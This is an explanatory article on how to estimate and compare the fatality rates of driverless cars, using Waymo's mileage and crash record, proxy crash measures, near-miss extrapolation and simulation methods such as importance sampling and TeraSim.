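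Demonstrating a large improvement also takes far fewer miles than demonstrating a small one, and the estimates in the billions apply to fleets that are only slightly safer than people. A fleet with a true death rate 80 per cent below the benchmark would have an 87 per cent chance of recording at most two deaths in 578 million miles, which is few enough to pass. Waymo would reach that mileage towards the end of 2027 at its present pace.

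### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its mileage and a comparison with human drivers for five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there without a human driver, up from 220.6 million at the end of March. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag opened and 82 per cent fewer with any reported injury. The March edition gave 94 per cent for serious crashes and the same figures for the other two.

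The 95 per cent figure depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than its benchmark predicts. Together with the percentage, this implies that the benchmark predicts about 58 and that Waymo had three. With a count of three, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

Waymo counts deaths among serious crashes. It doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

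By August 2026 there had been three fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo:

- San Francisco, January 2025. A car ran into the back of stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. SegmentFault, a website for software developers, gives the date as 19 January and describes a high-speed crash at a red light.
- Tempe, Arizona, 14 September 2025. An empty Waymo was slowing to 8 miles an hour to turn into a car park, according to the company's report to the regulator, NHTSA. A motorcyclist hit it from behind. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) adds that a second car struck the rider less than a second later and drove away.
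- Dallas, 7 August 2026. A car hit a man who was crossing the road, and the impact threw him against an empty Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports.

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) lists the same three crashes and says the Waymo was not considered at fault in any. L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) also found no sign that Waymo was at fault. The San Francisco death was the first in a crash with a truly driverless car, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 had a safety driver.

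There may be a fourth. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reports that a collision on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*, both Waymos had stopped at an intersection, and the person in critical condition was driving the car that hit them.

The Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas, so the 271.3 million miles include two fatal crashes, presumably two of the three serious ones. If so, a 95 per cent fall in serious crashes need not mean a similar fall in deaths.

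### Two fatal crashes or none

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, the exact 95 per cent range for the expected number of crashes is 0.242 to 7.22. The lower limit is the expected number at which two or more crashes would have a 2.5 per cent chance, and the upper limit is the one at which two or fewer would have that chance. Dividing both limits by the mileage gives a range of 0.09 to 2.66 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

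| Fatal crashes counted | Rate per 100 million miles, to March 2026 | Rate per 100 million miles, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.91 (0.11 to 3.3) | 0.74 (0.09 to 2.7) |
| Neither, because Waymo was not at fault | 0 (0 to 1.7) | 0 (0 to 1.4) |

In 2019 the US had 1.02 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a rate inside all four ranges. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 2.8 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo's record is consistent with a fleet ten times safer than human drivers and, if both crashes count, also with a fleet more than twice as dangerous as human drivers.

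Someone who wants a favourable result can argue that only the upper limit matters and put the whole 5 per cent chance of error at that end of the range. This lowers the limit for a record with no deaths from 1.36 to 1.10. With both crashes excluded, Waymo then passes the zero-death test against the US death rates for 2019 (1.11) and 2024 (1.20), but narrowly fails it against the rate for 2013 (1.09).

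Anyone who excludes blameless crashes from Waymo's count must also exclude them from the human benchmark. A car waiting at a red light can do almost nothing about a speeding driver behind it, whether a human or a computer is driving, and the US rate includes such crashes. If excluding them removed 40 per cent of the fatal crashes in the benchmark, it would fall from 1.02 to 0.61, and a fleet with no counted deaths would need to drive 490 million miles to beat it.

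Fault is also a poor guide to what a car's behaviour causes. After a rear-end collision, police usually blame the driver behind. In the Denver crash that Westword describes, two drivers complained that a Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason. The company replied that the car had stopped for a pedestrian, and police cited one of the drivers for following too closely. If driverless cars braked more suddenly than people expect, they could cause extra deaths in rear-end collisions without being at fault.

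There is no evidence that this happened in San Francisco or Tempe, but Waymo's own data show a much smaller advantage for front-to-rear crashes. It had 88 such crashes with injuries, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 predicted from the benchmark. The reduction at intersections is 96 per cent.

Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault, which seems the better rule because a comparison of expected fatalities depends on whether someone would have died if a person had been driving instead. In the San Francisco crash, a human driver would probably have been waiting at the same light. Counting every crash for both driverless and human-driven cars accounts for such cases on average, but it adds crashes that provide little information about the software, so the comparison needs more miles.

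Waymo also counts only crashes in which its car makes physical contact, to stay consistent with police data, which list only the vehicles that collide. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain. Such a crash would be left out of the comparison if nothing touched the Waymo, even if everyone in the truck had died. The rule therefore omits any deaths that a driverless car causes by obstructing other traffic without contact.

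### Crashes, vehicles and people

Comparing Waymo's 0.74 with the US figure of 1.02 makes Waymo look worse than it should, because Waymo's rate counts *vehicles in fatal crashes* per mile driven, while the US figure counts *fatal crashes* per mile driven by all vehicles. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has one crash in 100 miles. If one car belonged to a driverless fleet, that fleet would report one crash in 100 miles and seem twice as dangerous as the pair.

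The gap between counting crashes and counting crashed vehicles is large for crashes of all kinds. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If a fatal crash involved 1.5 vehicles on average, the right benchmark for Waymo would be about 1.5 per 100 million miles rather than 1.02. Human drivers would then be expected to have 4.2 fatal crashes over the same distance instead of 2.8. Waymo's two would look better, although a fleet as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about one time in five.

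Expected fatalities is a number of people, but the federal reports on driverless cars give only the most severe injury in each crash, so a collision that kills four people looks the same as one that kills one. Even with the right data, the same death can be counted more than once when a crash involves cars from more than one fleet. If each fleet counts every death in the crash, their totals add up to more deaths than there were.

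One solution is to divide each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. The San Francisco pile-up involved at least six vehicles and the Tempe crash three, so Waymo's share is about 1/6 + 1/3, or half a death. That gives a rate of 0.18 deaths per 100 million miles, a quarter of the rate with both crashes counted in full. The shares of all vehicles add up to the true number of deaths, so they can be used in a national total. Waymo objects that this method gives more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles, so a fleet's result depends partly on how many other cars happen to be nearby. With only two crashes, the uncertainty is very large under either method.

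### Which human drivers?

National averages include motorways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of about 23 deaths per 100 million miles for motorcycles, about 20 times the overall figure. Waymo therefore builds its own human benchmark from state police records and estimates of miles driven. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road where Waymo's cars operate, and excludes motorways.

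Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for location. Human drivers in the parts of San Francisco that Waymo serves have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.10 in Phoenix. A fleet that moved half of its driving from San Francisco to Phoenix could therefore cut its crash rate without any change in the software. To account for this, Waymo weights the human rate in each small area by the number of miles its own cars drive there, so the benchmark changes as the service does. The overall benchmark for serious crashes fell from 0.23 per million miles in the March edition to 0.21 in the June edition, probably in part because the cars had spread to quieter districts.

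Comparisons with human drivers also have to adjust for under-reporting. Driverless operators must report even minor collisions, but many human drivers never call the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury-crash rate accordingly. Without that correction, the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo applies no correction to serious crashes. Police rarely miss a road death, so comparing deaths would avoid most of this problem.

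Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

The average driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes drunk drivers. Alcohol is involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock. If almost all miles are driven sober, leaving out those crashes would lower the benchmark from 1.09 to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles and raise the mileage needed for the zero-death test from 275 million to about 466 million. This is a rough estimate, because nobody has good figures for how many miles people drive drunk.

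A benchmark from one year can also go out of date. The US rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and fell by more than a third by 2013, largely because cars became safer. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known exactly, and note that allowing for uncertainty about it would raise all their mileage estimates.

Insurers' comparisons offer a partial check. Waymo cites a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with it, which found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars overall. Compared with human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, the reduction was 90 per cent, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

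The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published a more independent study in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. To make the comparison fair, the researchers included only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

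The study covers roughly 50 million miles. Human drivers at the 2019 rate would cause about half a death over that distance, so the study can't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. It also depends on the researchers' judgement about which collisions a person would have reported. The institute's president, David Harkey, described the cars as safer "on a limited scale" and criticised the federal crash-data collection system. Operators don't have to publish their mileage, and most of Waymo's competitors release little or none, so outsiders can't calculate death rates for those competitors.

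### Old software and new streets

Waymo drove its 271.3 million miles over several years, using different software and hardware. The company pools the miles because smaller groups of them would give less certain results. It drove 50.7 million of those miles between April and June 2026, without a fatal crash in the five areas. Alone, that quarter's data can rule out only rates above 5.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than five times the US average. At 4 million miles a week, the company would have to leave its software unchanged for 69 weeks before a single version could pass the zero-death test.

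Pooling miles across software versions works if each version is at least as safe as the ones before it. Most updates probably are, since engineers test them and correct known faults, but the total mileage can't show whether the latest one is. Humanoid Liability's tracker records that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses. No child had died, so the count of deaths did not reflect this dangerous behaviour.

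New operating areas cause a similar problem. The LA Times reports that experts consider the safety record hard to judge because the data come from limited operating conditions. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, but the company plans to open in Denver before the end of 2026. The human comparison also excludes freeways. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after a series of incidents, and that the company suspended freeway driving everywhere.

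A small amount of unfamiliar driving can account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose a fleet causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles on familiar streets and 5 on a new type of road. If a tenth of its future miles are on the new roads, its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68, and nearly three quarters of the deaths happen on those roads. Nobody could predict this from the fleet's record on familiar streets, however long it was.

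### Conservative Bayesian inference

Besides road miles, engineers have evidence about a car from test tracks, simulations and earlier versions of the software, and a Bayesian can put this evidence into the prior. But as the previous section showed, the choice of prior can determine the result, and few people can honestly specify a full probability curve for a rate as low as one death in a billion miles. In conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, the assessor states only one or two beliefs about the rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them.

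Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the car's death rate is no higher than a target ε, set at a tenth of the human rate *p*. The least favourable prior puts all of that 90 per cent exactly at ε, the highest rate it allows, and the other 10 per cent just above *p*, where the car is more dangerous than a human driver but hardest to tell from a safe one. With θ for the 90 per cent, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver after *n* miles without a death is

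θ e^(−ε*n*) / (θ e^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ) e^(−*pn*)).

With *p* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, confidence that the car meets the target reaches 95 per cent after 76 million miles, compared with 275 million for the plain zero-death test. If the assessor is only 50 per cent sure at the start, it takes 300 million miles. If the assessor starts 95 per cent sure, the car passes without any driving. The method is therefore conservative about the shape of the prior but not about θ, the assessor's initial confidence.

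Deaths make the calculation much more sensitive. The least favourable prior puts the initial 90 per cent confidence at a rate of zero, which a single death disproves, so the assessor has to set a lowest plausible rate above zero. Suppose this is 0.01 deaths per 100 million miles, and treat each of Waymo's fatal crashes as one death. If neither crash counts, confidence rises from 90 to 99 per cent after 271.3 million miles. If both count, it falls to about 1 per cent, because two deaths are extremely unlikely at a rate that low. With both counted, confidence is only 56 per cent even if the lowest plausible rate equals the target.

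Engineers can use the same cautious approach to apply evidence from one software version to the next. If an old version is 99 per cent likely to be safer than human drivers, and engineers are 95 per cent sure that an update is no more dangerous, then the new version is at least 94 per cent likely to be safer than human drivers. Each further update at the same confidence lowers that minimum by another five points, to 49 per cent after ten updates. To keep it high, engineers need either new miles of driving or much stronger evidence that each update is safe.

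## Estimating deaths from injuries, minor crashes and near misses

Injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so a fleet can measure its injury rate long before its death rate. Human drivers in Waymo's five areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet that drove about 800,000 miles without an injury crash could show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower. To show the same for deaths, it would need to drive 275 million miles without one. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles of the company's early testing with safety drivers were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. Converting such counts into expected deaths requires an estimate of how often the less serious event leads to a death.

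### The ratio method

The simplest estimate multiplies two numbers:

*λ*death = *λ*lesser · *d*,

where *λ*lesser is the fleet's rate of some lesser kind of crash and *d* is the average number of deaths per crash of that kind. (Few crashes kill more than one person, so *d* is roughly the chance that such a crash kills.) The fleet has too few deaths to supply its own *d*, so analysts take it from human drivers. That assumes the automated system's crashes have the same mix of severity as human crashes.

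Waymo's data can be used to test this assumption at the level of severity just below death. In the edition that runs to June 2026, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, which is 5.6 per cent of their injury crashes. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 182 over its 271.3 million miles. If 5.6 per cent of those were serious, there would have been about ten serious crashes, but there were about three. The March edition gives a similar result. Its injury crash rates per million miles are 0.71 for Waymo and 3.91 for human drivers, and its serious crash rates are 0.01 (rounded) and 0.23. Over 220.6 million miles, the same calculation gives about nine serious crashes, but about three occurred.

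Chance is a poor explanation, because a fleet that expects ten serious crashes will have three or fewer only about 1 per cent of the time. The method predicted too many serious crashes here, but it could also predict too few. The same calculation predicts 78 crashes in which an airbag opened, and Waymo had about 80.

Waymo's correction for under-reporting also affects the test, because it applies to the injury benchmark but not to the serious-crash benchmark. Without the correction, the prediction would be about 15 serious crashes instead of ten. If some serious crashes involving human drivers also go unreported, the right prediction is above ten and the method's error is larger than it looks.

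The human ratio also varies from place to place. Serious crashes make up 6.0 per cent of human injury crashes in Los Angeles but 3.4 per cent in Atlanta, so applying one city's ratio to another could put an estimate off by a factor of about 1.8.

### The choice of lesser crash

Waymo's advantage over human drivers tends to grow with the severity of the crash. An early comparison by Kusano and colleagues, over 7.1 million miles, found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 per cent fewer injury crashes (cited in Jang 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). The IIHS study found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes (reported in Carrier Management 2026).

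Estimates of deaths therefore depend heavily on which crashes the analyst starts from. The table applies each reduction to the previous section's rough estimate that human drivers would have had 4.2 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

| Lesser crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Fatal crashes predicted for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Normally reported to police (IIHS) | 68% | 1.3 |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 82% | 0.8 |
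| Airbag opened in any vehicle (Waymo) | 82% | 0.8 |
| Serious injury or worse (Waymo) | 95% | 0.2 |

A company that chooses its proxy after seeing the results can cut its predicted deaths by a factor of six. The gap between proxies can be wider in a single city. In Austin, where the sample was small, the IIHS researchers found 4 per cent more reportable crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo calculates 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

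Serious crashes are closest to deaths and would normally be the best proxy, but Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes over this mileage, when 0.2 were expected. If that expectation were right, two or more would happen about 2 per cent of the time. Two crashes are not much evidence, but there is a plausible reason for the method to be too optimistic at this last step. In both crashes, another driver hit the Waymo from behind. As a car gets better at avoiding the crashes it can influence, the ones it can't avoid make up a growing share of the rest, and a ratio taken from ordinary drivers no longer fits them.

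The most minor crashes are the weakest proxy for deaths, partly because the rules for reporting them can change. Until June 2025, US operators had to report any property damage. Now they must report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, it involved only one vehicle, or the automated car hit another vehicle. The data therefore omit light bumps by other drivers but still include those by the automated car. Waymo (2025) concluded that no human benchmark matches this rule and stopped publishing the comparison with human drivers.

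### Different kinds of crash

Much of the ratio method's error probably comes from differences in crash type. About 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with 17 per cent in the human benchmark. Front-to-rear collisions tend to be less violent. Human drivers have about one airbag crash for every three front-to-rear injury crashes, but six for every ten injury crashes at intersections.

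An analyst can allow for this by estimating each type of crash separately:

*λ*death = Σ *λ*ⱼ · *d*ⱼ,

where *j* runs over crash types. This needs a classification that separates deadly types from mild ones, and not every dataset has one. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which compared early crash rates in San Francisco, had to work with a scheme that put collisions with cyclists and scooters under "Multiple Vehicle Collision".

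Kusano and colleagues divided Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly.

Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. This needs no mileage data, so it can cover every company that files federal reports. He used a language model to sort the written accounts of 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 into the categories used in a national sample of police reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path had 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among automated cars' crashes that they have among human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 0.19 to 0.56. The ranges cover several definitions of a reportable crash. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, the automated car hit the vehicle in front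 0.12 times as often as it was hit from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is 1.

These results undermine any estimate that uses one overall ratio from human drivers, though they don't measure how often the cars crash. Jang also found reasons to distrust common measures of severity.

- *Empty cars.* About 52 per cent of the driverless crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes he compared and in 66 per cent of the human ones, but in 44 per cent of the driverless crashes with a passenger. Empty cars thus explain about 42 per cent of the gap. An empty car really does put fewer people at risk, but the benefit shrinks if the company fills more of its seats.
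- *Towing.* In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, and in 159 the other party's vehicle did. Operators often tow a car because it can't resume driving itself, however light the damage, so counting tows makes its crashes look more serious than they are.
- *Company accounts.* Operators write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model, working from the descriptions, agreed in only seven. Jang therefore based his rear-end result on the recorded contact points.

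### From impact speed to a chance of death

Analysts can replace the average *d* with an injury-risk curve, which gives the chance of death for a particular person at a particular impact speed. A common form is

P(death | *v*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bv*))),

where *v* is the speed and the constants *a* and *b* come from past crashes. Pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants each need their own constants, and older people face a higher risk than younger ones.

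For people inside vehicles, *v* is usually delta-v, the change in their own vehicle's velocity during the collision. If two vehicles of masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ collide at a closing speed *s* and stay together, the first one's delta-v is *s* · *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂). If a van hits a car a quarter of its mass at a closing speed of 40 miles an hour, the car's delta-v is 32 miles an hour and the van's is 8. Adding up the risks of everyone involved gives the expected deaths for that crash, so empty seats add nothing to the estimate.

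The estimate needs the full spread of speeds because the risk of death rises steeply with speed. On a made-up curve for pedestrians with *a* = −6 and *b* = 0.12 per mile an hour, the chance of death is 0.8 per cent at 10 miles an hour, 8 per cent at 30 and 50 per cent at 50. If half of a fleet's collisions with pedestrians happen at 10 and half at 50, the average chance of death is 25 per cent, three times the chance at the average speed of 30. A few fast impacts can therefore add more expected deaths than many slow ones. Waymo reports that in 41 per cent of its collisions (leaving out those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), neither vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mile an hour. Those collisions contribute almost nothing to expected deaths.

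A curve fitted to police records alone will overstate the danger of low-speed impacts, because police never hear of about 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property.

### Fractional collisions

With a speed and a risk curve, analysts can also use crashes that nearly happened. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driverless-vehicle company Nuro does this. Its analysts find a conflict in which one road user surprises another and mark the moment when the second could first have noticed. They then simulate many reactions with different timing and braking, calculate the delta-v of any resulting collision, and weight each result by its probability. In one example, a cyclist crosses in front of a car, and the simulated reactions lead to an injury 20 per cent of the time, damage 30 per cent of the time and no collision otherwise, so the conflict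 counts as half a collision.

The team checked the method on 82 scenes from SHRP2, an American study that put recording equipment in volunteers' cars. Seventeen of the scenes were real collisions, and the method predicted 17.15 collisions. A version in which nobody reacted predicted 34.

The predicted total was close to the real one, but the method made errors that matter for estimating deaths. It predicted 2.1 collisions in the top severity class, where there were none, and only 3.2 in the lowest, where there were seven. The close match also depended on the mix of scenes. The team used 65 near-collisions and 17 collisions, from recordings that held 497 near-collisions and 33 collisions. If the chosen scenes were typical of the rest, the same method would predict about 59 collisions in the full set, which had 33. They may not have been typical, since the team used only near-collisions in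 which the other road user was at fault. On a second set of scenes, from dashboard cameras, the method predicted 79 collisions, but there were 131. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute much of that shortfall to a lack of near-collisions in the footage they bought.

Selection also affects the comparison with human drivers. Nuro's software crashed in 26 of 205 simulated scenes, while the original drivers had crashed in 103, a fourfold reduction. But many of the scenes were included because the driver had crashed, so slow reactions are overrepresented. A fairer comparison is with the 68 collisions expected from the modelled range of human reactions, which gives a 2.6-fold reduction.

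The method's main advantage is that it can produce information from short driving distances. Nuro replayed 250,000 miles of recorded driving with a new software release and found six conflicts that its own vehicle had started and that carried some risk. Their risks added up to 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 damage-only collisions. The total for the most severe class was zero, so the exercise gave developers something to fix but almost no information about deaths. Estimating deaths from a positive total would take a further step, because that class includes every collision with a delta-v above 20 miles an hour (or, for pedestrians and cyclists, an impact speed above 15) and doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

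### Extrapolating from the closest calls

Analysts can use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate crash frequency from near misses alone. They usually measure a near miss by its time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their speed and direction. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of near misses doesn't show how likely a crash is. Analysts therefore study how quickly near misses become rarer as the time to collision approaches zero.

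*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) sets out the steps. The analyst keeps only the conflicts with a time to collision below some threshold *c*, such as 1.5 seconds, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard curve for values beyond a threshold. Contact corresponds to a time of zero, so the chance that a conflict ends in a crash is

P(crash | conflict) = (1 − |*ξ*| · *c* / *σ*)^(1/|*ξ*|),

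where *σ* describes the spread of the close calls and *ξ*, which is negative in this form, describes how abruptly they run out. If the bracket is zero or less, the fitted curve ends before contact and the predicted chance is zero. If *ξ* is exactly zero the formula becomes e^(−*c*/*σ*). Multiplying by the number of conflicts, and scaling from the hours observed to a full year, gives crashes per year.

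The answer is very sensitive to *ξ*. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 conflicts below 1.5 seconds, with *σ* = 0.3:

| *ξ* | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 |
| −0.05 | 3.2 |
| −0.10 | 1.0 |
| −0.15 | 0.1 |
| −0.20 | 0 |

The analyst also has to choose *c*. A loose threshold includes ordinary driving, which may follow a different curve, while a strict one leaves little data. If *ξ* is −0.10, tightening the threshold to 1 second leaves about 160 of the 1,000 conflicts, and the standard error of *ξ* is then about 0.07. Moving *ξ* by that much in either direction, with *σ* held fixed, changes the prediction from 0.2 crashes to 2.3. This much uncertainty makes it easy to try several thresholds and report the most convenient result. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) warns that subjective thresholds can bias the results and proposes estimating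 the threshold from the data together with the other parameters. Its method estimated crashes better than two common ways of choosing the threshold, but a better threshold doesn't remove the need to extrapolate.

Automated cars are well suited to collecting such data because their sensors track what is around them. The review of roadside sensing cites work by Anis and colleagues, who used those sensors to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. To get from the estimated number of crashes to a number of deaths, an analyst also has to estimate the impact speeds and apply an injury-risk curve.

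### Failures that give no warning

All of these methods treat a death as the most severe event on a scale that also includes lesser events. That is reasonable for a car that follows too closely, which will have many close calls, some bumps, a few injuries and occasionally a death. A change that halves the bumps will probably reduce the deaths too. Lesser events are most reliable for comparing two versions of the same car, on the same streets and within one type of crash, provided that nobody has tuned the software to lower the count itself. The unknown *d*ⱼ is then about the same for both versions and cancels out.

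Extreme value theory extrapolates from near misses, so it can't estimate the risk of failures that produce none. For example, a car that sometimes fails to recognise a white truck brakes in good time when it sees the truck and hits it at full speed when it doesn't. Mechanical faults can behave in the same way. Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly the company's fault happened because a wheel came off, which no record of hard braking would have predicted.

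Such a failure can account for most expected deaths while barely changing the injury count. Suppose that Waymo's ordinary injury crashes are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers, which implies about 0.27 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If a hidden fault also kills one person every 200 million miles, the true rate is 0.77, nearly three times the estimate. Over 271.3 million miles, the fault would on average add between one and two crashes to about 180 with injuries, and there is a 26 per cent chance that it would cause none.

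## Calculating deaths by simulation and engineering analysis

Engineers can use simulation to test a car's software safely against dangers that a fleet on the road might meet once in a decade. They can also estimate the death rate by combining the failure rates of the car's parts with the frequency of hazards on the road. Both methods give an estimate before the car is on sale, but the estimate describes a model of the car and its surroundings.

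### How many simulated miles

The plain method is to simulate ordinary driving and count the deaths. If each mile has a probability *p* of a death, *n* miles produce about *np* deaths, and chance typically shifts that count by about √(*np*). The relative error *r* is therefore about 1/√(*np*), which gives

*n* ≈ 1 / (*p* · *r*²).

Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, close to that of American drivers, to within 10 per cent takes about 10 billion simulated miles. Even then, the error will exceed 10 per cent about one time in three. Reaching 95 per cent confidence takes 38 billion miles. The same formula gives Kalra and Paddock's figure of 8.8 billion miles of real driving when the allowed error is 20 per cent.

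The injury-risk curves of the previous section can reduce the number of simulations needed. The analyst records the probability that each simulated collision kills someone, rather than deciding at random whether it does, and averages those probabilities. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, do this for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In an example with illustrative numbers, they simulate a partly blocked lane 100,000 times and get a probability of severe injury of (5.6 ± 1.1) × 10⁻⁵. Counting each injury as present or absent would have required about 18 times as many runs for the same precision.

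### Making danger common

Importance sampling can reduce the amount of simulation needed by far more. The engineer makes dangerous events much more frequent in the simulator than on the road, then corrects for this in the final estimate.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once in 10,000 miles, and the car hits one in every hundred of these pedestrians. The true rate is one crash per million miles, and plain simulation would need 100 million miles to estimate it to within 10 per cent. Importance sampling takes four steps:

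1. The engineer makes a pedestrian step out in half of all simulated miles.
2. Over 20,000 simulated miles, about 10,000 pedestrians step out and the car hits about 100 of them.
3. Pedestrians stepped out 5,000 times too often, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.
4. The 100 crashes add up to 0.02 of a crash in 20,000 miles, or one per million miles.

With 100 crashes the relative error is about 10 per cent, so 20,000 miles have done the work of 100 million. In general the estimate is

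*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) · *f*(*x*ᵢ) / *g*(*x*ᵢ),

where *I* is 1 if run *x*ᵢ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, *f* is the real probability of that run and *g* is its probability in the simulator.

The method works only if *g* is above zero for every situation that can end in a crash. If the same car also crashes whenever it meets traffic lights that have lost power, which happens once in a million miles, its true rate is two crashes per million miles. If the simulator contains no traffic lights without power, the estimate stays at one per million with the same 10 per cent margin. Further runs narrow the margin but leave the estimate at half the true rate.

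Including the failure too rarely is hardly better than omitting it. If dead lights appear in the simulator a tenth as often as on real roads, each resulting crash has a weight of 10. A 20,000-mile run has only a 0.2 per cent chance of including such a crash, and if it does, the estimate jumps to about 500 crashes per million miles. The average over endless repetitions would be correct, so statisticians call the method unbiased. But 998 runs in 1,000 would give about half the true rate. Driving half of the miles under natural conditions prevents such large jumps, because no weight can then exceed 2, but the simulation would still usually miss the dead lights.

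Someone who wants a low figure can therefore leave out an awkward type of failure, and the result will look precise. They can also change the assumed frequencies. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, express the overall failure probability by multiplying the failure probability in each class of situation by that class's share of real driving, then adding the results. If a car fails in 1 in 1,000 situations at night and 1 in 100,000 by day, and 10 per cent of situations occur at night, it fails in about 109 situations per million. A company that assumes a night share of 5 per cent gets about 60 per million from the same test results.

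Counting the faults that testers find is no substitute for estimating how often a system will fail, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 per cent of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Repairing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

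### TeraSim and the Autoware planner

It is hard to choose by hand which events to make more common in simulation when several things must go wrong in sequence to cause a crash. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a reinforcement learning system to make that choice. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TeraSim*, cite this work as speeding up the estimation of collision rates by 1,000 to 100,000 times.

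TeraSim is an open-source traffic simulator that uses the technique. It starts with traffic modelled on recorded human driving and adds what its designers call adversities, such as a pedestrian running across the road against a red light. Each adversity has a behaviour, a probability and a condition that makes it possible. For instance, a rear-end collision becomes possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle that is at least 5 metres per second slower. The designers set the probabilities so that the overall accident rate matches real statistics, and the learning system then makes dangerous events more frequent for the car under test.

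Sun and colleagues tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. They estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. That is about 2,000 times their figure of 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ for the average human driver.

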